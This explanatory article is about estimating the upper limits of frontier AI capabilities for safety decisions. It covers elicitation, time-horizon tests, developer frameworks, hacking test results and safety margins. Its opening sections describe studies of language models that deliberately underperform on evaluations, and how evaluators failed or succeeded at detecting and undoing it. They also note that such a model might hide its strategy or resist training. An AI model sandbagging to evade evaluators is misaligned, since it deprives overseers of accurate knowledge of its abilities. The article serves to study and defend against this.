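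Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, tested how well this works against an opponent. One team trained five versions of Llama 3.3 70B. Two sandbagged on at least one evaluation, and the other three were honest but had distracting habits, such as switching languages or using too many double negatives. A second team had to work out which models were sandbagging.

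In the first phase, the second team could read transcripts, try prompts and examine the models' internal activations. After 160 person-hours, it had classified one of the five models correctly. It missed one of the sandbaggers and wrongly judged all three honest models to be sandbagging. In the second phase, it could also fine-tune the models on up to 16 demonstrations written by Claude Opus 4.1, a stronger model. Fine-tuning exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, but the team still classified only two of the five models correctly.

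Fine-tuning worked much better for recovering abilities than for detecting sandbagging. Training on a single correct demonstration from the evaluation restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. It also raised the scores of some models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. This ambiguity doesn't matter when estimating the upper end of a model's ability, because the higher score counts whatever its cause.

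However, the demonstration had to come from a task on which the model was sandbagging. Fine-tuning on other evaluations did not remove the sandbagging. If a tester has ten dangerous tasks and trains on five, a model that holds back on just one of the other five could still hold back on it after training.

*Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, August 2026) adjusts a model's activations along one direction, towards their level in honest answers. On eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, this recovered 94% to 101% of the gap between sandbagged and honest scores, without changing the weights. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction. A direction found with grade-school science questions also brought out hidden knowledge about dangerous subjects, so testers may not need a demonstration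 of the dangerous task.

Le and colleagues also found that as they moved the activations towards the honest level, accuracy stayed at the sandbagged level until the activations were nearly there, then rose. This is a problem for extrapolation, which needs partial progress to show up in the scores. A tester who stopped a little short of that point would see no sign of the hidden ability.

Le and colleagues found that the direction differs depending on whether a model sandbags because of its prompt, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A tester who doesn't know why a model is sandbagging, or whether it is, may therefore look for the wrong direction.

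All the models in these experiments underperformed because researchers had made them do so. Taylor and colleagues warn that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than a model that sandbags for its own goals. A model that reasons about its strategy might reveal that strategy in its reasoning, or it might adapt to resist the training.

The other problem is that researchers can check a recovery method only against abilities they already know about. Barnett and Thiergart make a related objection to fine-tuning, which needs examples of success. People can write these for known kinds of software vulnerability, but not for a kind that only the model could find. Reinforcement learning needs only a way to score answers, but it strengthens strategies that the model tries, and a sandbagging model could avoid trying the good ones. If a person can think of a strategy, the tester can suggest it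 and check that the model follows it.

### When the test becomes too easy

Tests also can't set an upper limit on a model's capability if the model passes all of them. If a model solves all 20 tasks of a certain length, we can be 95% confident that it can solve at least 86% of such tasks, but the result sets no limit on how well it could do on longer ones.

METR's time horizons have run into this problem. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length in human working time, as AISI does, but gives horizons for a 50% success rate as well as for 80%. METR runs each task six times and fits an S-curve to the results. In its usual form, the chance of solving a task of length t is

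P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls with length. Failures on long tasks are what keep h down. If the model solves everything, a larger h always fits better, and the best estimate is infinite.

Claude Opus 4.6 came close to this in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives its horizon as about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The test had only 19 software tasks that would take a person more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, so the upper limit depended mostly on a handful of tasks. The interval also covered only statistical noise in METR's own setup, and a better scaffold could have raised the upper limit further.

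Estimates then had to rely on judgement. In January, Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, Cotra's guess had risen to over 100 hours, if anyone could measure it. In May, when METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

METR has since added harder tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. This is far below Cotra's second guess, but it doesn't show that the guess was wrong, because the tasks are different.

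The new tasks may soon be too easy. Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons double about every 3.6 months, so models would reach tasks four times as long as today's horizon in about seven months. Each of those tasks would take a person 108 hours. To time two people on each of 50 such tasks, METR would have to pay for 10,800 hours of skilled work, which is more than five years of full-time work for one person.

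The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that an error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is much more certain than the horizons themselves.

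Difficulty for a model also does not rise steadily with the time a person needs. Fithian (2026, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for the models. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Setting an upper limit beyond the longest task in a test assumes that difficulty does not level off again among longer tasks.

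Even a well-measured 50% horizon is not an upper limit on the tasks a model can complete at least once. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR found that, on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Someone who needs only one success could therefore expect to get one on about two thirds of these tasks.

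Models still fail clearly on some work that depends on judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. But such tests are small because a person has to read every design. Even 60 useless designs in a row would be compatible with a model producing a useful one 1 time in 20.

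## What do safety evaluators do with upper-tail estimates?

Testing can't prove that a model is unable to do something, but a developer still has to decide whether to release it and with which safeguards. Evaluators usually get the best score they can in the time they have, allow for what they may have missed, and compare the result with a threshold. They rely mostly on judgement rather than on the statistics of maxima.

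### METR's guidelines

In 2024, METR published detailed elicitation guidelines to help testers estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without having to do all of that work first.

The tester has one set of tasks for practice and another for the final test. The first step is basic elicitation, which means training the model to follow instructions and use tools, and giving it the best scaffold available. If there are several versions of the model or scaffold, the tester uses the one that performs best. The tester then reads the failed attempts and sorts them by how easily someone could fix the cause:

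| Kind of failure | Example | Treatment in the final test |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious (easy to fix and unrelated to ability) | A bug cuts off the instructions, or the model refuses on ethical grounds | Fix it, or count the attempt as a success |
| Real (no obvious fix) | The model misunderstands a difficult technical idea | Count it as a failure |
| Trade-off (the fix may cause problems on other tasks) | The model checks every step and runs out of tokens | Fix it, or count it as a failure after a reasonable effort on the practice tasks |

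The tester keeps working on the practice tasks until no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major kind of failure. If new kinds keep appearing, dealing with the five most important is enough.

METR lets the tester rerun an attempt that failed for a spurious reason or count it as a success, and this choice can change the score. Suppose 40 of 100 attempts succeed and 15 of the 60 failures are spurious. Counting those 15 as successes gives a score of 55%. If the tester reruns them and they succeed as often as the other 85 did, the score is 47%.

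The guidelines also include checks for cheating and error. Excluding or rerunning attempts must not lower the total score. If the score is much higher on the practice tasks than on the final ones, the tester may have tuned the setup too closely to the practice tasks. METR also suggests trying the procedure on a password-locked model.

At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically and that their safety margin is large enough to cover later improvements. METR recommends checking both declarations afterwards. Another team can try to beat the score, and the testers can compare their forecast with what the model later achieves.

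METR hoped that a small, experienced team could do all this within a month. It warned that the result can be too low if testers mistake fixable failures for real ones, and too high if they make the opposite mistake. METR had not yet run a full evaluation this way and described its advice as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Testers often get less than a month with a model. METR had about ten days with OpenAI's o1 and could not confidently estimate an upper limit on its capabilities, because small changes to the scaffold had raised performance substantially and many of the remaining failures looked fixable.

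### What developers promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists seven developers whose policies cover elicitation, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. It lists twelve developers whose policies include rules for updating the policy.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for tests that approximate everything the expected attacker could get out of the model. OpenAI uses the most capable settings, the best scaffolds available and a version of the model that rarely refuses. If it plans to release the weights, it should also test what fine-tuning can do. It treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling". If a model sandbags, OpenAI must either overcome the sandbagging or use a conservative upper bound on what the model would score without it. Whether anyone can justify such a bound is disputed.

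Before testing, OpenAI sets indicative thresholds, scores that suggest a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. An internal group then weighs all the evidence and can ask for deeper tests. In August 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its safety framework.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets "alert thresholds" far enough below the dangerous level that a model should trigger an alert at one assessment before it can reach that level by the next. If progress speeds up, Google may test more often or move the alert thresholds.

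The buffer therefore has to cover the progress expected before the next assessment. Kinniment and colleagues estimated that time horizons double every 3.6 months. At that rate, a six-month buffer would have to allow for tasks about three times as long.

Google also warns that outsiders may put "significantly more effort into eliciting capabilities than we put into assessing risk". It makes an exception for AI research, where it doesn't expect anyone else to try much harder than its own staff. For that capability, it can also look at how much its models speed up its own work. This is a sensible use of the best performer, since the company's researchers already look for the strongest setup in their own work.

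Anthropic's 2023 policy called for spending 1% of compute on elicitation and leaving a sixfold buffer before a threshold. The company dropped both rules in 2024 because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), fixed methods become outdated and the science of evaluations was too immature to set the size of the buffer. Anthropic instead required matching the efforts of likely attackers and informally estimating how much capability further progress would add.

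The current version, in force since July 2026, has no specific elicitation rule. Instead, Anthropic publishes regular risk reports with its evidence about what its models can do and its reasoning about the danger. Anthropic can therefore adopt better methods as they appear, but outsiders can no longer check whether it met a stated standard.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety chapter promise state-of-the-art elicitation that at least matches what realistic attackers could do and reduces the risk of sandbagging. They also promise a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and later improvements. In May, OpenAI (2026) published an explanation of how its practices fit the Code and a similar California law.

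None of the three companies' frameworks now gives a number for the margin, so two companies could follow the same rules, get the same test scores and reach opposite decisions.

### What test reports count

The reports use different headline figures. In one comparison of open-weight and closed models, AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and reported the average success rate. That average suits AISI's purpose of estimating how many months the open models lag behind. An average at that token budget is a poor measure of the models' upper-end capability, since AISI's estimate of the time horizon is seven times as long with 50 million tokens.

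Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* counts every task the model solved at least once. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 19 of 197 challenges in one set, 7 of 11 long scenarios in another, and all 22 in a third. These figures measure coverage, so the average success rates could be far lower.

The choice between the best and the typical result hardly matters when a model succeeds every time. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes AISI's hardest simulated network, which has strong security and no deliberately planted way in. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, with a technical fault ending the twelfth. GPT-6.2 Astra's results put its success rate at 78% or more with 95% confidence, so one or two attempts would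 be enough for most attackers.

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, but this is weaker evidence of inability than it sounds. If it also had 12 runs, its true success rate could be as high as 22%, and at that rate someone who made ten attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

AISI and Irregular tested these models without the safeguards OpenAI uses for public release. Their results therefore describe what an attacker could do after bypassing the safeguards or stealing the weights. An ordinary user would get less help with hacking.

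A single test can also mislead evaluators about how close a model is to the limit. GPT-6 Astra completed AISI's hardest network, but Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* finds that the model left most of the medium and hard challenges in Irregular's largest set unsolved and solved none of the hardest group.

Readers also need to know which scores affect a decision. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separates the tests that inform the company's judgement about each threshold from those included only for information.

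### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose a developer runs a model 100 times on one simulated attack, and five attempts succeed. Its rule is to add safeguards if an attacker would have at least a 50% chance of completing the attack. To allow for better elicitation, it considers adding 0, 5 or 10 percentage points to the success rate of a single attempt. The attempts are independent.

| Attempts by the attacker | No margin (5% per attempt) | 5-point margin (10%) | 10-point margin (15%) |
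|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% | 15% |
| 3 | 14% | 27% | 39% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 56% |
| 10 | 40% | 65% | 80% |
| 100 | 99.4% | Over 99.99% | Over 99.99% |

The model stays below the line with three attempts or fewer, whatever the margin, and is far above it with 100, even without a margin. The size of the margin affects the decision only between those counts. At ten attempts, for example, the company releases the model without extra safeguards if it adds no margin, but adds safeguards if it uses either of the other two margins.

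For a small success rate p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts depends almost entirely on pk, and it reaches 50% when pk is about 0.7. That takes 14 attempts at a success rate of 5%, but only seven if the 5-point margin raises the rate to 10%. A margin that doubles the success rate therefore has about the same effect as doubling the number of attempts.

The number of attempts should match the attack the developer is worried about. If each attempt costs $10 and nobody notices the failures, almost any attacker can afford the $140 for 14 attempts. If the target's defenders shut the attacker out after three failures, the row for three attempts applies.

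Sampling error also matters, because five successes in 100 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from 1.6% to 11.3%. Even without a margin, the attacker's chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts could be between 15% and 70%, so the company can't tell whether the model is above or below the threshold. More test runs would narrow this range but wouldn't help the company choose a margin.

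The table applies only if the 5% is the success rate of a single attack. If it is an average over different attacks, extra attempts may add much less. This is one reason to report the range of forecasts that fit the data, as Singh and Singh recommend.

### Margins that prove too small

METR says its 2024 experiments on GPT-4 could inform the size of the safety margin. It measured gains of 8 points from its own work and 26 from OpenAI's further training. But a simple scaffold raised Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 by more than either, roughly 45 points after allowing for easier games.

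Test designers make similar misjudgements. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete *The Last Ones*, its simulation of a weakly defended company network. AISI then built harder simulations, and by December two models had solved the hardest. AISI had expected that test to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

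Developers can also fall short of their own standards. After a year, Anthropic reviewed how well it had followed its first policy (Anthropic, 2026). Some tests had lacked basic techniques such as best-of-n selection. The tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer, so the stated buffer offered little assurance there. Anthropic still judged that the risk of seriously underestimating its models was low.

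A developer could instead base its margin on how far each earlier model's score eventually rose above the first estimate. If the next model's rise is equally likely to take any rank among all the rises, it has a 1/(n + 1) chance of exceeding the largest of n earlier ones. With 19 earlier models, a margin equal to the largest past rise would be enough 95% of the time. Few developers have 19 comparable models, though, and the rises may be growing as models get better at using tools. Even so, the margin would be based on a record that outsiders could check rather than on a guess.

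### Cautious assumptions that add up

Combining several cautious assumptions can put every model over a safety threshold. Suppose a model fails all 100 of its test attempts. An evaluator takes 3%, the 95% upper confidence limit, as its success rate, doubles it to allow for weak elicitation, doubles it again for future scaffolds, and assumes the attacker makes 20 attempts. The calculated chance that at least one succeeds is then 92%, although nobody has seen the model succeed.

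Even the weakest model could not pass this test. Under the same assumptions, about 350 failures in a row would bring the calculated chance below 50%, so the evaluator can stay equally cautious if it pays for a larger test. The developer should work out in advance how many failures it would need to pass, because running a test with only one possible result wastes money.

Multiplying worst cases also exaggerates the total uncertainty when the cases are independent. If three such cases each have a 5% chance, all three have only a 1 in 8,000 chance of happening together. Suppose three independent corrections each multiply the success rate by a log-normal factor with a median of 1 and a 5% chance of exceeding 2. Multiplying the three 2s gives 8, but the combined factor has a 5% chance of exceeding only 2^√3, or about 3.3. The correct figure is closer to 8 if the corrections have a common cause,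 such as one new scaffold that makes several estimates too low.

Too much caution has drawbacks. Constantin reports that the monitoring OpenAI introduced for Astra adds about 20% to its use of computing power. Under the 2025 framework, if a model reaches the highest threshold, called Critical, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic said it dropped preset tests in 2024 because they could miss new risks and could also be much stricter than the real danger justified.

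Cautious assessments sometimes turn out to be right. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the Critical threshold for hacking. Twenty-five days later, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that it had. Waiting for that confirmation before preparing safeguards would have delayed them by those 25 days.

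In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Its decision to report on sabotage risk didn't depend on that judgment, because it had already promised a report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. Taking a precaution whether or not a model has crossed the threshold makes sense when the precaution is a report. It is much harder to justify when the precaution is a halt to development, so a developer would still have to choose a margin for that decision.
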